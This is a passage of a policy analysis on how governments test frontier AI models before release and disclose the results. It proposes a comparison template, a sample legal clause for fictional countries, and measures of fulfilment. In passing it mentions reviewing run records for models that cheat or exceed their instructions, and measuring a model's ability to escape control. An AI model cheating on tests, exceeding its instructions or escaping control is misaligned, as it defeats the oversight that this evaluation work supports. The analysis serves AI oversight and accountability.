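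A summary is the simplest compromise, but it can hide how weak a test was. For example, two laboratories could each report that a model "did not complete the attack" when one made 10 attempts and the other made 300. The true success rate could be as high as 26% in the first case but only about 1% in the second. A standard checklist would prevent much of this confusion by requiring every summary to give the model version, the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools, and whether the safeguards were on, none of which would help an attacker much.

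Scores also leave out how a model behaved. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A checklist should therefore cover whether testers reviewed the full record of each run and whether they found the model cheating or exceeding its instructions.

Delayed publication suits findings about flaws that a developer can fix. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI, for example, described the ChatGPT Agent flaws publicly only after it had repaired them. A government could publish each finding once the developer has fixed the problem, or after 90 days if it has not, so that the delay does not become permanent. For a dangerous ability that nobody can fix, it could publish the score and keep the method confidential.

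The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the American benchmark will stay classified and proposes adding a check within the classified system. The NSA director now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluations, and agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for trusted partners. The research centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

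### Sharing between governments

The Bletchley statement of 2023 included a plan for governments to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed. There is little public evidence that they have shared results beyond a few close partners. The American and British institutes voluntarily tested two American models together in 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Wider cooperation has focused on testing methods. An international network of government testing bodies, founded in November 2024, has agreed on practices for automated evaluations, as described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Shared methods make results easier to compare but don't give governments access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked two companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had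 reviewed them, though it later reportedly withdrew the request.

Classification makes sharing harder because a government that receives another's secrets usually needs permission to pass them on. The eleven governments that backed the Bletchley testing statement, counting the EU as one, would need 55 agreements if each pair made its own. Publication reaches all of them at once, along with every other country. When CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2, any government could read the kind of information that the Bletchley plan promised only to some, and only where sharing was "appropriate". The halt has therefore affected foreign governments as much as the American public.

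A government could share more without publishing everything. If it found a serious danger in a model, it could tell every country where the model was about to launch what kind of danger it was, such as attacks on industrial equipment, and give the details only to countries that could keep them secure. The countries it warned could then prepare their defences or ask the developer for an explanation.

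### Comparing tests whose results are secret

Suppose a company launches the same model in Aldria and Berrin on 1 April. Aldria classifies its findings but publishes the basic facts of each test on launch day. Berrin publishes both the basic facts and its findings.

| | Aldria | Berrin |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | State laboratory | Developer |
| Version | Final | Two weeks older |
| Dates | 2 to 31 March | 20 to 28 March |
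| Dangers tested | Hacking and biological weapons | Hacking |
| Safeguards | Tested on and off | On only |
| Findings | Classified | No successful attack |

An outsider can see that Aldria's laboratory spent 30 days on the final version and examined two dangers, while Berrin's developer spent nine days on an older version and examined one. Berrin's published result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the developer never tested the model without its safeguards. The outsider learns more about the testing from Aldria's entry than from Berrin's, although Aldria's contains no results.

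A foreign government could use Aldria's entry to decide whether the test is worth asking about and which parts it would need to repeat. It couldn't tell from the entry whether the model is safe or whether the laboratory's tasks were difficult enough. A careless laboratory could fill in the same entry after a poor test, so someone with a security clearance would still have to check the work.

Publishing these facts carries some risk. An entry published before launch would reveal a company's plans, so Aldria waits until launch day. If a laboratory listed biological weapons only when it was worried about them, the listing would reveal its concern. It should therefore test every covered model for the same list of dangers and keep any follow-up tests off the public record until the danger has passed.

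For the record to work, the rule on coverage must also be public. If a model above Aldria's threshold is missing from its list, outsiders who know the threshold can ask why nobody tested it. The American order's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing model escaped testing or was never covered.

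## Writing a commitment that can be compared

Aldria's public record gives the facts of a finished test. To judge them, outsiders also need to know what Aldria had promised, in a form they can compare with Berrin's promise. The laws, bills and agreements discussed so far do not share a common form, but together they contain most of the parts for one.

### A one-page template

The template below has one field for each of the six parts of a commitment. A government picks from the permitted entries, gives a figure in the stated unit, and supplies evidence that an outsider can check. The last column shows which laws, bills or proposals each field draws on, and marks anything without a precedent as "new".

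| Field | Permitted entries | Unit | Evidence | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A rule based on training compute, developer size, test scores or a mixture | Operations, dollars over a stated period, or tasks solved | Text of the rule; list of covered models released | Thresholds in the EU AI Act, SB 53 and FRONTIER Act; EU list of models |
| Tester | Developer; evaluator the developer chooses; tester the state chooses | One entry for each danger tested | Tester's name and who pays it | Types from the FRONTIER Act; ranking by who chooses is new |
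| Outside access | Any of: answers, written reasoning, copy without safeguards, token probabilities, fine-tuning, internals, company records and staff | Items on the list; attempts per task | Tester's signed statement of what it received | List from Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues; statement is new |
| Timing | Ordinary internal use, first outside use, public launch or publication of weights, with a minimum period before it | Days of working access | Date access began; date of the event | Fixed period from the American AI Security Act; counting only working access is new |
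| Effect on release | Developer can decline the test; must take it but decides alone; must also notify the state; needs consent | Days allowed for a decision, and what happens if it is late | Legal provision | FRONTIER Act and American AI Security Act; single scale is new |
| Disclosure | Public, regulator only or classified, for each of four things: the fact of the test, method, findings and repairs | Days after release | Published record | Redaction rules in SB 53; the four-way split is new |

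A government can also enter "none" or "undisclosed" in any field. "None" means it has made no rule, and "undisclosed" means it has a rule that outsiders can't read.

The access field counts only what testers outside the company receive. Berrin's developers can see everything in their own models, so without this limit Berrin would get the highest entry for letting companies test themselves. The scale for the effect on release begins with the developer's right to decline, because otherwise a voluntary scheme and a compulsory one can have identical entries.

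### A sample clause

The wording of the commitment matters as much as its fields. The White House Accord states that "we believe each company should implement" its four layers of controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that a government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall", because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. Its writer worked at the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

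A firm verb is not enough by itself. The Bletchley governments "will plan" to share test results, and a government could keep that promise by holding one meeting. Each sentence also needs an act that somebody can check and, where possible, a date. A clause for Aldria might read:

1. This commitment covers every general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Minister may add a model by publishing its name and the reason.
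2. The State Laboratory shall test each covered model for hacking ability and for help with biological and chemical weapons.
3. The developer shall give the Laboratory a near-final version of the model, a copy without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and enough computing time for 30 attempts at each task.
4. The Laboratory shall have working access for at least 30 days before release. Release occurs when the developer first gives a third party the model for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except mainly for evaluation. Publishing the weights is a separate release.
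5. The developer shall not release the model without the Minister's consent. If the Minister has not decided within 14 days of the end of testing, the developer may release the model but shall not publish its weights.
6. On the day of release, the Laboratory shall publish the model version, the test dates, the dangers tested, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on. It shall publish its findings within 90 days, except details that would help an attacker.
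7. Each January, the Minister shall publish a list of the covered models released in the previous year and mark those that the Laboratory tested as this clause requires.

The definition of release follows California's law (as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack) and the text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives. That bill also treats publishing a model's weights as an event that starts a new duty. Paragraph 5 adapts the American AI Security Act's rule for late reviews so that the weights are withheld. The figures are examples, and a government could change any of them without making the clause harder to compare.

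If a developer gives the Laboratory working access on 3 March, testing can end on 2 April, and the Minister has until 16 April to decide. A journalist could use the published record to check whether everyone had kept to those dates.

### Six arrangements in the template

The table fills in the template for the two American arrangements, three other jurisdictions and one American bill.

| Commitment | Coverage | Tester | Outside access | Timing | Effect on release | Disclosure |
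|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Undisclosed | Federal agencies | Undisclosed | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Developer can decline | Assessments classified |
| US: agreements | Models from five developers; choice of models undisclosed | CAISI (now CAISSI) | Frequently a copy with reduced safeguards | Before public availability; minimum undisclosed | Developer can decline | No new reports since July |
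| EU AI Act and Code | Above 10^25, plus designated models | Evaluator the developer chooses, with exceptions | "Appropriate" | 20 business days as an example, tied to no event | Developer notifies and decides; Commission can restrict later | Full report to officials, public summary where necessary |
| UK | No rule in law | UK AISI | Agreed with developers | No minimum in law | Developer can decline | UK AISI chooses |
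| China's filing | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Provider or an assessor it hires; officials can retest | Answers and samples of training data | Before public launch | Regulator must accept the filing | Results go to the regulator |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Covered foundation models; threshold not reported | NSA | Full access, plus training and safety information | 30 days, with a possible 30 more, before release | NSA recommendations generally binding; release allowed if review is late | Not reported |

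The executive order binds the government less than its row might suggest. The Federal Register text gives agencies 60 days to set a threshold and design the framework, but gives no one a right to enforce the order against the government. A developer that hands over a model therefore can't use the order to make officials test it, finish within 30 days, or explain the result.

The last row comes from press accounts of the bill. "Full access" is the wording in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the additional information and the late-review rule. The Commerce Department would still have to write regulations for covered models, so some entries might change after the bill passed. "Not reported" means that these accounts don't give the detail, not that the government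 is keeping it secret.

### When one commitment is stronger than another

One commitment is at least as strong as another only if it is at least as strong in every field. If each is stronger in some field, the two are unranked. In symbols, with *a*₁ to *a*₆ for the entries of commitment A and *b*₁ to *b*₆ for those of B,

A ≥ B only if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every field *i* from 1 to 6.

The meaning of "at least as strong" depends on the field. For coverage, commitment A must include every model that commitment B includes. For access, A's testers must receive every item that B's receive. For disclosure, everyone who learns something under B must learn at least as much under A. For the tester and the effect on release, which have scales running from weakest to strongest, A's entry must rank at least as high as B's.

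For one timing rule to be at least as strict as another, it must count back from an event that is at least as early and require a period that is at least as long. Suppose Aldria requires 20 days before first outside use, and Berrin requires 30 days before public launch. Testing has to start earlier under Aldria's rule if a developer gives partners the model a month before the public, but earlier under Berrin's if everyone gets it on the same day, so the two rules are unranked.

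The original commitments of Aldria and Berrin are also unranked. Aldria covers more models, uses a state laboratory, gives it more time and can refuse a release. But Berrin's developers publish a summary of their results, while Aldria shares its results only with the government and the developer. If Aldria also published a summary with as much detail, its commitment would be at least as strong as Berrin's in every field. Aldria's minister can use the rule to see that this one change would rank Aldria above Berrin, which a single score would hide.

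The rule often gives no ranking. If each of the six fields were equally likely to favour either country, independently and without ties, one country would win all six only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)^6). In practice, the fields are connected, since a government that wants strict timing probably also wants a strict effect on release, and ties are common. Even so, most pairs in the table are unranked.

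If a commitment leaves a field undisclosed, the entry could be anything from the weakest to the strongest. A ranking has to hold for every possible entry, so one secret field usually means that two commitments can't be ranked. For example, the American AI Security Act would be stronger than the executive order on timing and on the effect on release, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it would also cover every model that the order covers. The order's threshold is classified, and a small model that is good at hacking might cross it without counting as a covered foundation model under the Act.

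The bill ranks at least as high as Britain's arrangement in every field, whatever its threshold and disclosure rules turn out to be, unless British agreements with developers contain unpublished terms. Britain has no coverage rule in law, sets no minimum period, lets developers decline, and doesn't oblige UK AISI to publish. Both use a state tester, and the bill requires full access, which no arrangement could exceed. However, no model has been tested under the bill, while UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so a ranking of commitments has to be read alongside a measure of what governments have done.

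### Why a weighted total can mislead

Officials and journalists will want a single number for each country. The usual way to get one is to award points in each field, multiply them by weights, and add them up. The example below gives the EU and China up to three points in each field, based on rough judgments made only for illustration.

| | Coverage | Tester | Access | Timing | Effect | Disclosure | Total, equal weights | Total, timing and effect doubled |
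|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| China | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

With equal weights, the EU leads China by 11 to 10. If timing and the effect on release count double, China leads by 15 to 14. Neither set of weights is wrong. Someone who cares most about stopping a bad release has good reason to double those two fields, and someone who wants independent scrutiny would double others.

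The points also hide differences between the rules. China's and the EU's coverage rules both get two points, although China's applies to public services of any size and the EU's applies to large models that may never serve the Chinese public. China gets three points for requiring consent, but its pass marks mostly concern the content of answers, so the requirement would not stop a model that is good at hacking.

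The comparison rule needs no weights. If country A is at least as strong as country B in every field, A's total is at least as high under any weights, because each term in its sum is at least as large. If each country is stronger in some field, anyone can put either one ahead by giving nearly all the weight to a field where it is stronger. The rule therefore keeps exactly the rankings that no choice of weights can reverse.

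### Measuring whether a government keeps its commitment

A fulfilment measure compares what a government promised with what happened:

fulfilment = covered models tested to the stated standard before release ÷ all covered models released.

The "stated standard" is what the government itself entered for the tester, access and timing. A new version of a model counts separately if the commitment requires a new test for it. Models that are never released don't count, so a government's score doesn't fall when it refuses a dangerous model.

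Suppose developers release 40 covered models in Aldria in a year. The laboratory had the full 30 days before release to test 30 of them, and less than 30 days to test another four. It tested three only after release, and nobody outside the companies that developed them tested the other three. Aldria's fulfilment is 30/40, or 75%. If the government reported "37 models tested", the figure would be accurate but would hide that seven of those tests were too short or came after release.

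Readers need the template to interpret the measure, because Berrin's rule requires only a test by the developer, so Berrin could score 100% with far less scrutiny than Aldria gives at 75%. With only five covered models a year, one missed test lowers the score by 20 points, so governments should publish the two counts as well as the percentage.

Aldria can also raise its score without doing more testing. If it moves its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, perhaps only 16 of the 40 models remain covered. The laboratory had tested 15 of those to the full standard, so fulfilment rises to 15/16, or 94%. If the laboratory then stops testing the other models, it does half as much work as before and fulfilment stays at 94%.

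A second figure with a shared denominator would reveal this. Governments could agree on a reference list, such as every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and released in any participating country, and each could report the share of that list it had tested. In the example, Aldria's share falls from 30/40 (75%) to 15/40 (38%) as its own score rises. The EU's list of systemic-risk models could be a starting point, although it will miss models that never reach the EU market. A government with good reasons for narrowing coverage, such as concentrating on the most dangerous models, could explain them next to the two figures.

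### Counting a joint test

Joint tests create a different problem because both countries can count them. Suppose Berrin now also has a state laboratory, and developers release the same 20 covered models in both countries. Aldria's laboratory tests eight alone, Berrin's tests six others alone, and the two test another four together. Aldria reports 12 tests and Berrin reports 10.

| | Models tested | Share of 20 |
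|---|---|---|
| Aldria | 8 + 4 = 12 | 60% |
| Berrin | 6 + 4 = 10 | 50% |
| Sum of the two reports | 22 | 110% |
| Different models tested | 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 | 90% |

Each country can fairly count the joint tests in its own score, because a laboratory examined those models before they reached its public. Adding the two countries' reports together, however, would count those models twice. A combined total has to count each model once, which requires both countries to publish model names and versions. A country can also count a joint test only if the test met its own standard, so a country that promises 30 days of testing can't count a test that lasted 20.

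Countries could go further and count each other's separate tests. Both scores would then be 90%, with no extra work for either laboratory. This would be reasonable if the other country's tests covered the same dangers and its entries for the tester, access and timing were at least as strong. Otherwise, Aldria could reach 90% by accepting tests that it would have rejected from its own laboratory.

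Whether a real joint test counts would also depend on how the commitment defines release. The American and British institutes examined Kimi K3 after Moonshot had opened it as a service but before the planned publication of its weights. Neither country could count that test if release meant first outside use, but both might if it meant publication of the weights and a selection of tests were enough to meet their standards.

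### What published totals leave out

The best-known total is CAISI's "more than 40" evaluations, from NIST's May 2026 announcement. It can't be used to calculate the fulfilment measure because the announcement doesn't list the models or give the number released.

The announcement describes evaluations before public release and assessments after deployment, then gives a total of "more than 40 such evaluations", which could mean one kind or both. Some of the evaluated models were still unreleased, so they don't belong in the calculation yet. CAISI may also have evaluated a single model several times, by testing successive versions or by testing separately for hacking and for biological weapons.

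Suppose developers had released 25 models that should have been tested before release, and CAISI had completed exactly 40 evaluations. If 12 evaluations took place after release, six concerned unreleased models, and the other 22 covered 11 models twice each before release, fulfilment would be 11/25, or 44%. If instead five concerned unreleased models and the other 35 covered all 25 released models before release, ten of them twice, fulfilment would be 100%. The published total is consistent with either case.

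A running total also never falls, so CAISI could complete its 50th evaluation in a year when most new models reached the public untested.

The FRONTIER Act would supply part of the missing count of new models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to register, and the Under Secretary would keep a public registry of them. Outsiders could use the registry to count the reports that these developers would have to publish on new models, then ask how many of those models an outside body had tested. They would still miss confidential deployments until the reports became public, and small developers would not appear in the registry.

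### Objections to a fixed form

Because technology changes quickly, a form written in 2026 may be useless by 2029. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The objection is right about the form's entries, since training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year and a compute threshold can fall 25-fold behind in two years.

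But the form's fields will last longer than its entries. Whatever abilities models have in 2029, a government will still have to decide which ones to test, who tests them and when. Each form should therefore carry a date and a version number, and governments should review the entries regularly. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a defunct US bill that would have created an office to review AI models for national security risks. The bill would have required recommendations for updating its coverage definition at least every two years. At the present pace of AI development, a yearly review would be safer. When a threshold changes, the government could report fulfilment under both the old and new rules for one year, so that readers can separate the effect of the new rule from any change in testing.

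The fields could become outdated if developers began to train models continuously while customers used them, because there would be no finished version to test before release. The timing field would then have to describe regular checks instead of a period before release.

Governments are also likely to pledge only what they already do, as the companies that signed the White House Accord seem to have done. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that the commitments did not appear to go much further than existing ones, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. A template would not make a reluctant government more ambitious, and it might give some governments public credit for doing nothing new.

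Writing down existing practice is still useful, because practice can change without notice. Britain tested Anthropic's models before release for years, then missed one in September after the White House had reportedly asked the company to hold it back. Neither government had published a rule that this broke. If the American template had said "partner laboratories receive models within 14 days of our own", the government would have had to publicly amend that entry or visibly breach it when it asked for a model to be withheld.

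Precision could also reduce participation. Eleven governments, counting the EU as one, backed the vague Bletchley statement, and fewer would probably sign a clause with numbers and dates. The template limits this loss because it sets no minimum. A government can take part by entering "none" in five fields. This commits it to nothing new but tells other governments where it stands. Some would still decline to avoid embarrassment.

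The template also does not need eleven governments to begin. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted definite terms in 2024 when a single agency negotiated with them, and two governments whose laboratories already test together could adopt the form between themselves. But which governments sign matters more than how many. Most developers of frontier models are American, so if the other ten governments made precise commitments without the United States, their laboratories would still need American permission to see most of the models.

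The most serious objection is that one secret field can make commitments impossible to compare. If the United States keeps its threshold classified, nobody can rank its commitment or calculate its fulfilment, even if it fills in the other five fields carefully. A government could solve this by publishing a minimum. For example, it could promise to test every model above 10^26 operations, plus any others that meet a classified standard. Outsiders would then judge the commitment and its fulfilment by the public minimum. The classified standard could only add models, so it could never make the commitment weaker than it looked.

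A floor would not reveal the hacking tasks or the score that triggers a review. However, officials would have to test some models that the classified standard would have skipped, such as a large model that is poor at hacking. They could give those models a shorter test. The same approach works for access and timing, where a government could publish "at least 20 days" without explaining why it takes longer on a particular model.

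An outside check could add some confidence in the secret part. The Federation of American Scientists models its proposed check on the system American agencies use to approve cloud services, in which an independent assessor examines the evidence before the agencies decide. Under a similar arrangement, one of the cleared research centres it proposes could confirm publicly each year that officials had applied the classified standard to every model they should have. Readers would have to trust the centre, but would no longer rely entirely on the agency that sets the standard.

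### What to standardise first

Governments could begin by standardizing how they record dates and model versions, which requires no new science. They would need a shared definition of the four release events, a rule that the testing period starts when the laboratory gets working access, and a common way to identify a model version. Developers already have this information. A foreign official could use it to work out how long a laboratory had a model before each event, even if the two countries disagreed about which event counts as release.

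Countries could next agree on how to count training operations. They can keep different thresholds, but they should agree on whether the count includes synthetic data and training by an earlier developer. They could agree on the access list at about the same time. A laboratory can state whether it had a copy of the model without safeguards, and how many attempts it made, while keeping its tasks secret.

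The test methods will take longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of plans for a federal framework, lists things such plans rely on that do not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures of a model's ability to improve itself or escape control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects this work to take several years. It warns that if Congress overrides state AI laws before then, the country could lose those rules without having a working replacement. The template does not create that risk, because a government can fill it in without repealing anything.

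Companies are also working on standards, and the signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to do so. The Center for AI Safety thinks this promise could be the most important part of the document if it protects them from antitrust claims. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Companies could safely give technical advice, such as how to record working access, but governments should write the rules on dates, coverage and who must be told, since these determine how long a competitor has to wait.

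The effect on release should probably come last. Governments disagree about whether the state should be able to stop a release, and no technical standard will settle that. They can still describe their different choices on the same scale.
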